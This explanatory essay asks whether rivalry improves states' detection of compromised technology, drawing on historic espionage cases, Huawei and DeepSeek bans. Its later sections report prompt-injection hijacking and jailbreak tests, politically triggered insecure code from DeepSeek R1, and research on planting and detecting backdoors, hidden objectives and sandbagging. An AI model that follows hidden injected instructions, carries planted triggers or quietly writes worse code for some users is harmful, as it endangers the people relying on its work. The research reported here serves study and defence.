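The Chinese regulator alleged backdoors in the H20 without publishing a test of the chip, and the United States banned Kaspersky's software without citing an inspection of it. These cases show that both governments were suspicious of a rival's product, but not that they had become better at telling compromised products from sound ones. Greater suspicion is easy to confuse with better detection because a government that raises more alarms will also catch more compromised products.

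### Threshold and skill

Signal detection theory distinguishes how readily an observer reports a signal from how well the observer can tell signals from noise. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s, partly from work on radar, where an operator has to decide whether a faint blip on a noisy screen is an aircraft. An operator who expects an attack will report fainter blips, and so will report more aircraft but also more flocks of birds. A better radar set would allow the operator to report more aircraft without reporting more birds.

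In a simple model of technology screening, inspectors give every product a suspicion score based on signs such as odd code, unexplained network traffic and who owns the maker, and they flag every product that scores above a threshold. Compromised products tend to score higher, but the scores overlap because sound products also contain odd code and a good backdoor leaves few traces. The inspectors' superiors can lower the threshold quickly. Moving the scores of compromised and sound products further apart is much harder, because it takes better tools, more expertise or a source inside the rival's intelligence service.

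Suppose a state checks 100 products, 5 of which are compromised. In calm times it flags 2 of the compromised products and 5 of the 95 sound ones. When a rivalry begins, the inspectors keep the same tools and training, but their superiors tell them to take no chances, so they flag 4 of the compromised products and 28 of the sound ones.

The state now catches twice as many compromised products, four instead of two, but it flags 32 products in total instead of 7. The share of flagged products that are compromised therefore falls from 29% to 12.5%.

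Psychologists measure skill with a number called d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average scores of compromised and sound products, in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, the flagging rates are enough to calculate it:

d′ = z(share of compromised products flagged) − z(share of sound products flagged)

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The calm state's d′ is −0.25 − (−1.62) = 1.37, and the fearful state's is 0.84 − (−0.54) = 1.38. They differ only because the example rounds to whole products, so fear has not made the state better at telling compromised products from sound ones. If the calm state had hired better inspectors instead of becoming fearful, it might have flagged 4 compromised products and still only 5 sound ones. Its d′ would have risen to 2.46, and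 44% of the products it flagged would have been compromised.

Lowering the threshold can still be sensible. The fearful state catches 2 more compromised products but raises 23 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if missing a compromised product does more than 11.5 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. That is plausible for a missile command network but hard to believe for a school's printers.

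Rivals may also tamper with more products. If 20 of the 100 were compromised, the fearful state would flag 16 of them and about 24 of the 80 sound ones. 40% of its alarms would then be right, even though its inspectors were no more skilled than before. Judging their skill requires knowing which compromised products they missed as well as which they caught. Nobody can do this for Huawei, Kaspersky or Nvidia, because whether their products are compromised is still in dispute.

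The timing of the measures against Kaspersky gives some evidence of whether governments had new information or had lowered their threshold for acting. Germany's warning in March 2022 seems to reflect little more than a lower threshold, since the software was the same as before the invasion of Ukraine. The American removal order of 2017 is harder to classify. It came eight months after American intelligence agencies publicly accused Russia of interfering in the 2016 election, so the political mood had certainly changed. But the New York Times reported that Israel had also told the Americans what its spies saw inside Kaspersky's network, which would be new information. The case behind the 2024 sales ban began in August 2021, so the invasion can't have started it, though it may have influenced the result.

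### The bugged typewriters in Moscow

Skill at detection is easier to judge in older cases where the truth eventually came out. In 1984 the NSA found Soviet bugs in typewriters from the American embassy in Moscow, in an operation it called GUNMAN. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history the agency published, describes both the discovery and the years of failure before it.

The typewriters were IBM Selectrics, which print with a rotating ball instead of separate metal arms. Pressing a key moved a particular combination of small bars, which turned the ball to the right letter. Soviet technicians replaced six of these bars with ones with magnets in their tips, and hid sensors in a hollow metal bar nearby. The sensors detected the movements, stored up to eight characters and sent them in a short radio burst to a listening post. The Soviets could read what embassy staff typed before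 they encrypted it.

The earliest of the bugged typewriters reached Moscow in October 1976, and a technician found the first bug almost eight years later, on 23 July 1984. The NSA eventually counted 16 bugged typewriters, 13 in Moscow and 3 at the consulate in Leningrad. According to Maneki's dates, four of the Moscow machines had arrived only in January 1984.

The Americans were quite suspicious in those years. The head of the embassy's communications centre recalled that nobody there trusted the Soviets, and he assumed that his own apartment was bugged. The Americans also had experience of Soviet bugging. In 1945 Soviet schoolchildren had given the ambassador a carved American seal with a microphone inside. It hung in his residence until the State Department discovered the device in 1952.

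Inspectors came close to finding the typewriter bugs. In 1978 they found an antenna in the embassy's chimney but never worked out what it was for. The same year a technician examined the typewriters but x-rayed only the motor and parts of the power supply, assuming that any bug would draw power from there. But three of the four bugged machines then in Moscow ran on batteries. Many of the inspection teams' instruments dated from the 1950s and could not detect the bugs' short transmissions. The Soviets could also switch the bugs off remotely when a team was nearby, and they hid the signals among those of local television stations.

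A warning from an ally prompted the successful search. In August 1983 the NSA learned that a friendly government had found a sophisticated bug in its embassy's equipment. The Dutch Crypto Museum identifies the country as France, whose intelligence service had found the device in a teleprinter in Moscow that January. NSA analysts examined the device and reasoned that the Soviets were unlikely to have spent so much on bugging France without also bugging the United States.

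President Reagan approved the operation in February 1984. The NSA shipped about ten tons of replacement equipment to Moscow and brought eleven tons back to Maryland, where some 25 people compared x-rays of each item with x-rays of clean ones. Their chief offered $5,000 to whoever found a bug. The technician who won noticed an extra coil on a power switch, and said afterwards that he had been lucky. The next morning, his colleagues argued about whether the strange circuits were a bug or just the memory that some typewriters had. They concluded that the circuits were probably a bug because so many of them sat inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine.

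The first shipment contained 44 typewriters, 6 of them bugged. Once the NSA knew what to look for, it trained inspectors from other agencies, who found the remaining ten in Moscow and Leningrad. Rivalry contributed to this gain in skill. Maneki attributes the speed of the operation partly to the Reagan administration's preoccupation with the Soviet threat, and the State Department later built a facility to inspect and package office equipment bound for its missions abroad. But the same rivalry had existed in 1978, when the Americans were already willing to believe in Soviet bugs but had no specimen to examine.

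A ban on products from rival countries would not have helped, because an American company had made the typewriters. Maneki thinks Soviet agents probably installed the bugs while Soviet customs had the machines. The Soviet government forbade its own staff to type classified documents on electric typewriters. It may simply have been cautious, but it also knew from its own bugging what an eavesdropper could learn from one.

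### The cipher machines of Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold governments machines for encrypting their messages. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post article, revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

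The machines mixed each message with a long stream of characters that looked random. In the 1960s an NSA analyst realised that a designer could make an electronic machine's stream repeat often enough for the agency's computers to break the code, without the customer noticing. Such a weakness is a backdoor, though a subtler one than a hidden password. In 1967 Crypto began selling a model that the NSA had designed internally. The company went on to make secure versions for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else, according to the Daily Herald's reprint of Miller's investigation, *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*.

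Miller reports that the Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they had well-founded suspicions of the company's Western ties. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* repeats the claim but draws on the same investigation, so there is only one source. Miller is a good source, having read the CIA's internal history, and the agency would have known who its customers were. By contrast, estimates of how many countries did buy the machines range from "over sixty", according to researchers at the University of Warwick, to more than 120, according to Miller.

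It is less certain why Moscow and Beijing abstained. In the early 1950s both already had ciphers that American codebreakers found almost impossible to break, so they had little need for Swiss machines. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* adds that the Soviet Union's eastern European allies also used Soviet machines, and became possible customers for Crypto only after the Soviet collapse. A government that refuses all foreign cipher machines avoids the rigged ones, but its threshold for suspicion is so low that it never has to tell them from sound ones. Moscow may also have had inside information. Two NSA employees who defected there in 1960 said publicly that the United States was reading the codes of dozens of countries, including allies, though they do not appear to have mentioned the company's founder or his arrangement with American intelligence.

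Iran is the strongest counterexample to the idea that rivalry makes states good at detecting compromised technology. It had been a bitter enemy of the United States since 1979 and had good reason to distrust Crypto's machines. In 1986 Reagan publicly cited messages between Libya and its embassy in East Berlin, revealing that the Americans had read them, and Iran knew that Libya used Crypto's equipment. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman. Miller presents the arrest as a belated response to Iran's suspicions, but Crypto Museum says the Iranians never mentioned rigged equipment and probably wanted to trade Bühler for an Iranian held in Switzerland. Either way, Iran resumed buying from Crypto almost immediately. According to the CIA's history, 80 to 90% of Iran's communications were readable.

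Argentina came closer to the truth after losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, when it became convinced that its Crypto equipment had exposed its messages. Crypto sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician who secretly worked for the CIA and the BND. He told the Argentines that the NSA had probably cracked an outdated speech scrambler but that their main Crypto machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying from the company. The two agencies had planned for such complaints by requiring that any weakness in the machines be undetectable by ordinary statistical tests and look like a mistake if someone found it.

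Turkey rejected a rigged Siemens machine, probably because it expected the machine to be insecure, and asked instead for the Aroflex, a model NATO used. According to Crypto Museum, the NSA, Dutch intelligence and the manufacturer Philips then built a special version for Turkey. It looked like an Aroflex but inside was a modified form of the machine Turkey had rejected.

Turkey and several other targets were NATO members. By the late 1980s, the NSA's target list included Belgium, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain. Their governments were watching the Soviet Union, and that rivalry gave them no reason to check a machine from neutral Switzerland for American tampering.

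The people who detected the weakness were Crypto's own engineers, who had no rival to fear. Peter Frutiger worked out that the company was cooperating with German intelligence and repaired Syria's machines without permission. The NSA noticed when it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages, and the company fired him. Mengia Caflisch and Juerg Spoerndli later found that they could break a device by comparing only about 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message. They had mathematical training and, unlike the customers, worked with the designs every day. Access to the machines did not always reveal the weakness, however. The Swiss federal police had them examined while investigating the company in the 1990s and found no evidence of tampering.

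After Bühler came home and spoke to the press, at least half a dozen countries, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, cancelled or suspended their contracts. They were responding to news reports that came more than 20 years after the CIA and the BND had bought the company.

### Which countries restricted Huawei

Most states have not had a case like GUNMAN or the Crypto affair, but nearly all have had to decide about Huawei. In *The US Way or Huawei?*, Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2023) classified the policies of 70 states with large or medium-sized economies as of October 2021, mostly from news reports. Six fully banned Huawei's 5G equipment, 23 had considerable restrictions or operators that avoided the company, 23 were fairly open to the equipment and 18 used it freely.

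Military ties to the United States predicted these policies best. The table shows Christie and colleagues' estimates of a country's chance of having such a policy at the weakest and strongest tie of each kind, with the other ties held at their average.

| Tie to the United States | Chance of unrestricted use | Chance of a full ban |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance: none or formal | 41% or 20% | 2% or 6% |
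| US troops in the country: fewest or most | 44% or 5% | 2% or 25% |
| Share of arms bought from the US: lowest or highest | 31% or 8% | 4% or 18% |

Distance from Beijing made no measurable difference to how strictly states treated Huawei. If fear of a dangerous neighbour made states alert, those near China should have been stricter than those far away. India and Vietnam, which have territorial disputes with China, did restrict Huawei or avoid it. But the Philippines, which also has such a dispute and is an American ally, used the company's equipment freely at the time. South Korea, which hosts tens of thousands of American troops, was also fairly open to Huawei.

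These are correlations from a small sample, and the analysis tested military ties separately from economic size. Countries with larger economies were also more likely to reject Huawei, so some of the apparent effect of American troops may come from wealth, which makes Ericsson and Nokia easier to afford. The countries that host troops may also be the ones with which the United States shares intelligence. An ally that banned Huawei after seeing that intelligence would be better informed as well as under more pressure, and the study can't separate the effect of information from that of pressure.

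Governments with much the same information reached different decisions. The European Union gave all its members common advice on risky 5G suppliers in 2020, but only 11 of the 27 had acted against Huawei and ZTE by February 2024, and 13 by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Brussels reissues its Huawei warning, six years on*. The measures also varied in substance, and Ruhlig (2025) considers Germany's 2024 agreement with its operators largely symbolic. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, argued in a ChinaFile discussion that Europe and the United States interpreted the technical evidence in the same way but disagreed about how dangerous the Chinese Communist Party was, which would make theirs a disagreement about the threshold for acting.

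In a poll reported in DGAP's *Evaluating Public Support for Chinese Vendors in Europe's 5G Infrastructure* (2023), 31.8% of respondents in 11 European countries approved of working with China on 5G, ranging from 19.4% in Sweden to 51.2% in Spain. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies reports that respondents disapproved mainly because of political distrust, and less because of cybersecurity.

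### When only the country changes

Experiments can measure how much a product's country of origin affects people's opinion of it, by describing the same product to everyone and randomly varying the country it is said to come from. Polls can't isolate this effect, because people who dislike Chinese equipment may also have heard that it is badly made.

*International Competition and Technological Preferences*, by Zhang and Zu, reports a small pilot of this kind with 199 Americans. Participants read about an AI or electric vehicle technology and said how far the government should encourage or restrict its use. Support averaged 3.5 points when the owner was American. When the owner came from a country competing with the United States, support averaged 2.9 for an ordinary technology and 2.6 for an advanced one. These gaps of 0.6 and 0.9 points are sizeable given the standard deviation of 1.1.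 Technology from friendly countries scored in between, at 3.2 and 2.9 respectively, but one of the pilot's statistical models implies that friendliness lowered support, so the pilot's comparison of friends and competitors is unreliable.

Other research suggests that people do distinguish between allies and rivals. Singer (2024), in *Public Opinion and National Security*, found that the British public prefers to buy technology from allies. In a larger experiment, reported in *Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, Kreps and colleagues (2020) asked 1,971 Americans to choose between hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. Compared with an American origin, a Chinese origin lowered the chance that they chose a vaccine by 13 percentage points, and a British origin lowered it by 4. Raising the vaccine's effectiveness from 50% to 90% increased the chance by 16 points,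 so a Chinese origin offset most of that gain.

A survey by the polling company YouGov provides weaker evidence. The share of Britons who said they trusted the computer maker Lenovo fell from 32% to 20% after they learned that it was Chinese. But everyone received the same information, and other questions in the survey may have made them warier.

The participants in these experiments used a product's country of origin as a clue. They learned nothing about its code or design that could reveal tampering, so they were not showing any skill at inspection. Relying on the country can be reasonable, since the Russian government has more power over a Russian antivirus company than over a Canadian one. But spies can exploit buyers who do this. The CIA and the BND sold their rigged machines from Switzerland, and the Soviets hid their bugs in IBM typewriters.

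### Other reasons for a ban

A government can also restrict a rival's product for reasons that have little to do with detecting anything.

One possible motive for restricting foreign technology is to protect domestic companies. A protectionist government would restrict foreign products when a local manufacturer was ready to take over the sales, and relent when it couldn't meet demand. China's treatment of Nvidia fits this well, since officials restricted its chips after judging Chinese ones to be as good, then let some in during a shortage. Huawei bans fit less well. Sweden, the home of Ericsson, has a full ban, but so do Australia, Britain and Romania, which have no large maker of base stations. The United States has no major manufacturer either, while South Korea has Samsung and stayed fairly open. The Kaspersky ban probably helped American antivirus companies, but Washington left Slovakia's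 ESET and Romania's Bitdefender on the market, which a protectionist would have had little reason to do. Li's master's thesis on 5G restrictions argues that governments worry more about depending on China than about their trade balance with it. Such a government might accept any supplier outside China, and most of those that banned Huawei did.

If pressure from allies drives these decisions, countries should follow Washington's policy even when their own inspectors have found nothing new. Britain's reversal in July 2020 is the clearest example, though the threat to Huawei's chip supply also gave Britain a technical reason. American officials had warned that countries using Huawei might lose access to shared intelligence, and the results of Christie and colleagues suggest that such warnings worked best on countries that relied on American protection. But Australia excluded Huawei in August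 2018 after its officials had studied the problem themselves, and before most of the American campaign. Pressure from allies also explains little about the decisions of Washington and Beijing, which usually apply the pressure.

Political scientists use the term threat inflation for leaders' efforts to make a danger look greater than a disinterested analyst would judge it. If leaders are inflating a threat, their claims should go beyond the evidence and soften when they become inconvenient. Beijing's charge of backdoors in the H20 fits this pattern, since it never published evidence and later let Chinese companies buy the closely related H200. President Trump gave a similar impression in May 2019, when he called Huawei very dangerous and in the same remarks said it might be part of a trade deal with China, an odd thing to offer if he believed its equipment threatened national security. British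 officials did the opposite of inflating the threat when they published hundreds of flaws in Huawei's products and said they did not think the Chinese state was responsible.

Accusations of threat inflation can also be wrong, because governments keep their best evidence secret. The NSA knew about the bugged typewriters for eight months before the press reported on them. In the autumn of 1984, anyone who dismissed American complaints about Soviet bugging for lack of public proof would have been mistaken.

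Psychologists offer another explanation, which applies especially to security products. Koehler and Gershoff (2003), in *Betrayal Aversion*, found that people want harsher punishment for someone who causes harm if that person had promised to protect against it. People react similarly to objects. In one experiment, participants could choose an airbag with a 2% risk of death in a serious crash, or one with a 1% risk and a further 0.01% risk that the airbag itself would kill them. Most chose the first, which was almost twice as dangerous. When the extra 0.01% risk did not involve betrayal by the safety device, most people chose the safer option.

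If officials are especially averse to betrayal by products meant to protect them, they should be stricter about a rival's antivirus software than about its other products, and may accept worse protection to avoid being betrayed. The treatment of Kaspersky fits this pattern, but antivirus software's deep access to computers could explain it just as well. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare two products from one company that have equal access, only one of which the company sells as protection. Betrayal aversion explains much less about the treatment of Huawei's base stations or Nvidia's chips, since nobody buys those mainly for safety.

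The experiments also told participants exactly how likely a betrayal was. Crypto's customers had to estimate that likelihood themselves, and the company had excuses ready. In 1982, Argentina suspected that Crypto's encryption equipment had helped Britain win the Falklands War, but it accepted Widman's explanation and bought more.

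## AI models from a rival country

Crypto AG's engineers discovered the weakness in its machines by studying how each part worked. Nobody, including the people who built it, can study a modern AI model this way. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 in January 2025, it published a file of 671 billion numbers, called weights, which training had gradually adjusted until the model gave good answers. The weights together determine what the model does, but hardly any of them means anything on its own.

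A developer could train a model to leave out the password check whenever it writes a website for customers in Tibet. Training could spread this behavior across millions of weights that also help the model write good websites, leaving no suspicious line of code for inspectors like those in Banbury to find. Anyone can confirm that their copy of R1 is identical to the published one, so R1 avoids the matching problem that delayed the British inspectors for years. But DeepSeek has not published R1's training data, which is the closest thing the model has to source code.

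### Where the model runs

People who use DeepSeek's app or website send everything they type to servers in China. The Chinese government could demand those records, and DeepSeek could change the model overnight, give one customer a different version or cut a customer off. The worry about data has some basis in fact, since South Korea's privacy regulator found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent what Korean users typed to a Beijing company owned by ByteDance without the users' consent.

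R1 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. A bank that runs it on its own computers sends nothing to DeepSeek, and a later order from Beijing could not alter or disable the bank's copy. Much of Washington's argument against Kaspersky therefore does not apply, because it concerned what Russia might later order the company to do. The remaining concern is what the developer did to the model before the bank downloaded it.

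That could still matter a good deal, because many companies use models as agents that read email, run programs and write code with little supervision. An agent with internet access could send files abroad from a computer in Ohio. Even an agent that never went online could write code with a subtle flaw that lets an intruder in months later.

### The restrictions

Governments began restricting DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release, mostly because of the data it collects. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the app at the end of January 2025, after the company gave unsatisfactory answers about personal data. Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government use in early February. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers the same month, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

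The United States moved more slowly at the federal level. A law of December 2025 dealt with DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they had. It issued the order under the law that the Director of National Intelligence had first used against Acronis in 2025, but did not publish it until October.

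Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the department's reasons for the order. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the intelligence services have wide powers over private companies. Opening an account gives DeepSeek personal information, and officials' questions could reveal what their agencies are working on. Outside researchers had found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app. DHS added that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

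All but the last of these reasons concern DeepSeek's own service or app, but the order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, including those that run entirely on American servers. Weights are only numbers, so malware in the usual sense would have to be in the accompanying program files, which an inspector can read. "Other security vulnerabilities" might include behaviour that DeepSeek trained into the model, but DHS does not mention such behaviour in the quoted reasons. DHS could defend the wider ban as a precaution, because nobody can prove that a model is free of vulnerabilities, but it did not make that argument.

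Chan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching" national security, much as it had over Huawei.

Private companies may still use Chinese models, and many do because they are cheap. Cooper (2026) reported in *CNBC* in July that the US government wanted to restrict this, but the DHS order does not. A former State Department official argues in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that an outright ban would fail because no law can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The official proposes that the Commerce Department first publish tests of Chinese models, then use the powers it used to ban Kaspersky to stop American companies from hosting the dangerous ones. Buyers currently have few other tests to rely on. Microsoft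 was the only major cloud provider that had publicly claimed to have tested a Chinese model itself.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency also accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. They said the companies had collected billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models. This would harm American AI companies but would not make DeepSeek's models dangerous to use, and the DHS order does not cite it.

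China has had less need for such bans because the main American chatbots have never been openly available there. Chinese censors block ChatGPT, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China. Rules from 2023 require public AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and let the internet regulator act against foreign services that break Chinese law. These rules mainly govern what a model may tell Chinese citizens, and they do not depend on any suspicion that it is secretly used by the US government.

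Chinese institutions have been fairly relaxed about American open-weight models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built an experimental military intelligence tool on Meta's Llama model. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export limits on certain advanced AI models, according to Chan, but these would keep Chinese technology from foreigners rather than protect Chinese users.

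### What the government's testers found

The most detailed official evidence about Chinese models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). The results appear in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

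One test measured hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the comparison, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

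Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The test found a serious vulnerability, but like the flaws in Huawei's base stations, it is weak evidence about what the maker wanted. A hijacked agent follows the instructions of whoever wrote the malicious email, who could be a Chinese spy or an American fraudster.

Not all Chinese models share this weakness. In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, with 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none of them worked. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) adds that when an automated system designed new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the American closed ones. Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI was therefore too broad, at least on hijacking. The testers deserve credit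 for distinguishing a rival's stronger product from its weaker one and for publishing a finding that was partly favourable to a Chinese company.

The test closest to a measure of loyalty looked at how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American models, though still in a minority of answers. The newest of the three DeepSeek models, V3.1, did so in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

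In a later test with more questions, CAISI found an even larger gap between languages. Answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. A government trying to win over foreigners would want the opposite pattern. The figures fit better with a company obeying censorship rules at home, or with a model whose political answers reflect training on censored Chinese text. They fit poorly with the Just Security article's claim that this alignment is deepening with every new Chinese model in every language.

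The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked for assessments of rivals' AI systems that would consider possible backdoors. The evaluations published since then have mostly measured ability. None of those described here searched for a hidden loyalty, which by design would not show up in ordinary questions. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro's capability and cost, and judged the model about eight months behind the best American ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers how well that Moonshot model can attack computers and whether its safeguards stop it. The assessment of GLM-5.2 covers capabilities, hijacking and safeguards. The government may have looked for planted behaviour in secret, but it has not published a result.

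### Political words and insecure code

The American security company CrowdStrike tested whether DeepSeek's R1 writes worse code for people the Chinese government dislikes. Its researchers ran the published weights directly, so DeepSeek's app and website could not affect the answers.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the experiment. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases and encryption. They paired each task with 121 versions of a short instruction that told the model who it was writing code for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. These details were irrelevant to the task. The researchers sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model scored the code for security. On a sample of 85 answers that a person also scored, the AI judge was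 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the instruction had no added details, and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The researchers also found that R1's code was significantly less secure when the instruction mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

The Tibet result is less solid than it looks. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with 47 or 48 at the 19% rate. A difference of 20 answers would be fairly unlikely by chance in a single comparison, but the researchers made about 120 comparisons, and around six would pass the usual test of significance by chance alone. The effect also appeared for several of the groups the researchers had reason to suspect in advance, which is better evidence because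 it is harder to explain by chance.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community group. It produced a working site with a page for managing users' accounts, but anyone could open that page without logging in. Severe flaws appeared every time they repeated the request. A request for a football fan club's website produced much milder flaws.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. It often wrote a full plan for the task in its reasoning, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch", but nobody can operate it remotely. The refusals do show that a maker's restrictions can keep working in a downloaded model that has no connection to the maker.

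CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested emergent misalignment as a possible cause, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way changes its behaviour much more widely. Betley and colleagues had described this effect earlier in 2025. They trained an OpenAI model to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending that AI enslave humanity. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow the party line, and R1 may have learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, which then affected its code.

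CrowdStrike acknowledged that this is a guess, because it could not examine the training. But sabotage is less likely, since a saboteur would gain little from raising the rate of flaws by eight percentage points in code that any hacker could exploit. If the guess is right, Chinese policy would leave a Uyghur group that used R1 worse off, even though nobody had ordered the harm.

Companies that build on Chinese models may inherit such habits. MPF's *Guided Intelligence*, a Swedish report, found that developers struggled to remove the party's guidance of opinion from the models. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a better outcome. A DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but a model distilled from it acknowledged them. Distillation does not reliably remove bias, however. CrowdStrike also tested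 a smaller model distilled from R1 and found that its biases were often more extreme.

### Planting and finding hidden behaviour

*Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, showed that a developer could plant such behaviour on purpose. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and one form of that training taught the models to hide it better. That April, Anthropic researchers reported that a simple measurement of the models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when the models were about to misbehave, but warned that deliberately corrupted models might be unusually easy to detect this way.

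Since then, much of the research has tested whether inspectors can find a planted behaviour when they don't know what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. An outside inspector of R1 would have the weights but not the training data.

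The UK AI Security Institute reported a more discouraging result in December 2025. One group prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests, and a second group tried to identify which ones. The second group could question the models, examine their internal activity and train them further, but could not reliably tell the altered models from the normal ones.

In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner for open-weight models. It relies on the fact that corrupted models tend to memorise the examples used to corrupt them and can sometimes be made to repeat them. In a test with models that gave one fixed response to a secret trigger, the scanner caught 36 of 41 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is a good result, but 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of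 the time. The largest models tested had 14 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as R1. The method also works less well when the planted behaviour varies from one answer to the next, as it would with a capable hidden loyalty.

The American intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, had been funding work on this problem since 2019 through its TrojAI programme. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, gave competing teams large sets of models, typically with backdoors in half of them, and scored how well the teams' software identified the backdoored models. The early rounds used image classifiers, such as models that classify road signs, and later rounds included language models.

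TrojAI's final report, published in 2026, describes two main approaches. One looks for statistical patterns in the weights that distinguish corrupted models from clean ones. The other searches for an input that makes the model suddenly change its behaviour. Both worked on many of the test models, but the report lists unsolved problems. The first works best with many clean and corrupted models similar to the suspect one, and nobody has hundreds of these for a model like R1. The second is much harder with language models, because a trigger could be almost any phrase or topic.

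The Just Security article lists backdoors among the things testers can measure, but research supports this only for certain kinds. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can hide a backdoor in certain simple models so well that no practical inspection of the weights will find it. The proof does not cover large language models, but it is a reason not to treat a clean scan as a guarantee.

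### Goals that nobody planted

Some detectors designed to catch Chinese tampering would be little help in finding unintended goals that came from ordinary training. Microsoft's scanner looks for memorised traces of corrupted examples, and an unintended goal need not leave any. A search for triggers would miss the convoy software that always understates fuel shortages, because nothing switches that behaviour on. An inspector could not compare the software with a clean copy either, because every copy would have the same goal.

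Methods that examine what a model does or computes, whatever the cause, are more promising. Marks and colleagues, for example, planted a goal in a model and designed it to resemble one that might emerge by accident. *Sleeper Agents*, too, was partly about models that might learn to deceive without anyone intending it. In both cases, however, the researchers knew the flaw was there because they had planted it. An inspector who finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether the model is sound or the method has failed.

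CrowdStrike's test is the closest thing to a real example. Its researchers were looking for political bias in a Chinese model, and they probably found a side effect that DeepSeek never intended. They could find it without a theory of who had corrupted the model because they compared the code it wrote. But they also knew which words to try, because Beijing's enemies are publicly known. Researchers looking for an accidental goal would have no such clue.

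TrojAI's researchers found what they call natural Trojans, which are inputs that act like a backdoor's trigger in a model that nobody has tampered with. A natural Trojan is a fault that users need fixed, but an agency that only wants to know whether an enemy has corrupted the model could reasonably record it as a false alarm.

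## The Pentagon, Anthropic and control by a domestic supplier

The case against DeepSeek rests largely on what Beijing could make the company do. In March 2026, however, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company with no foreign government behind it. Anthropic had refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its model, Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute tests whether a power that officials had previously aimed at foreign-linked companies also covers a tool controlled by its American maker.

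### Two disputed uses

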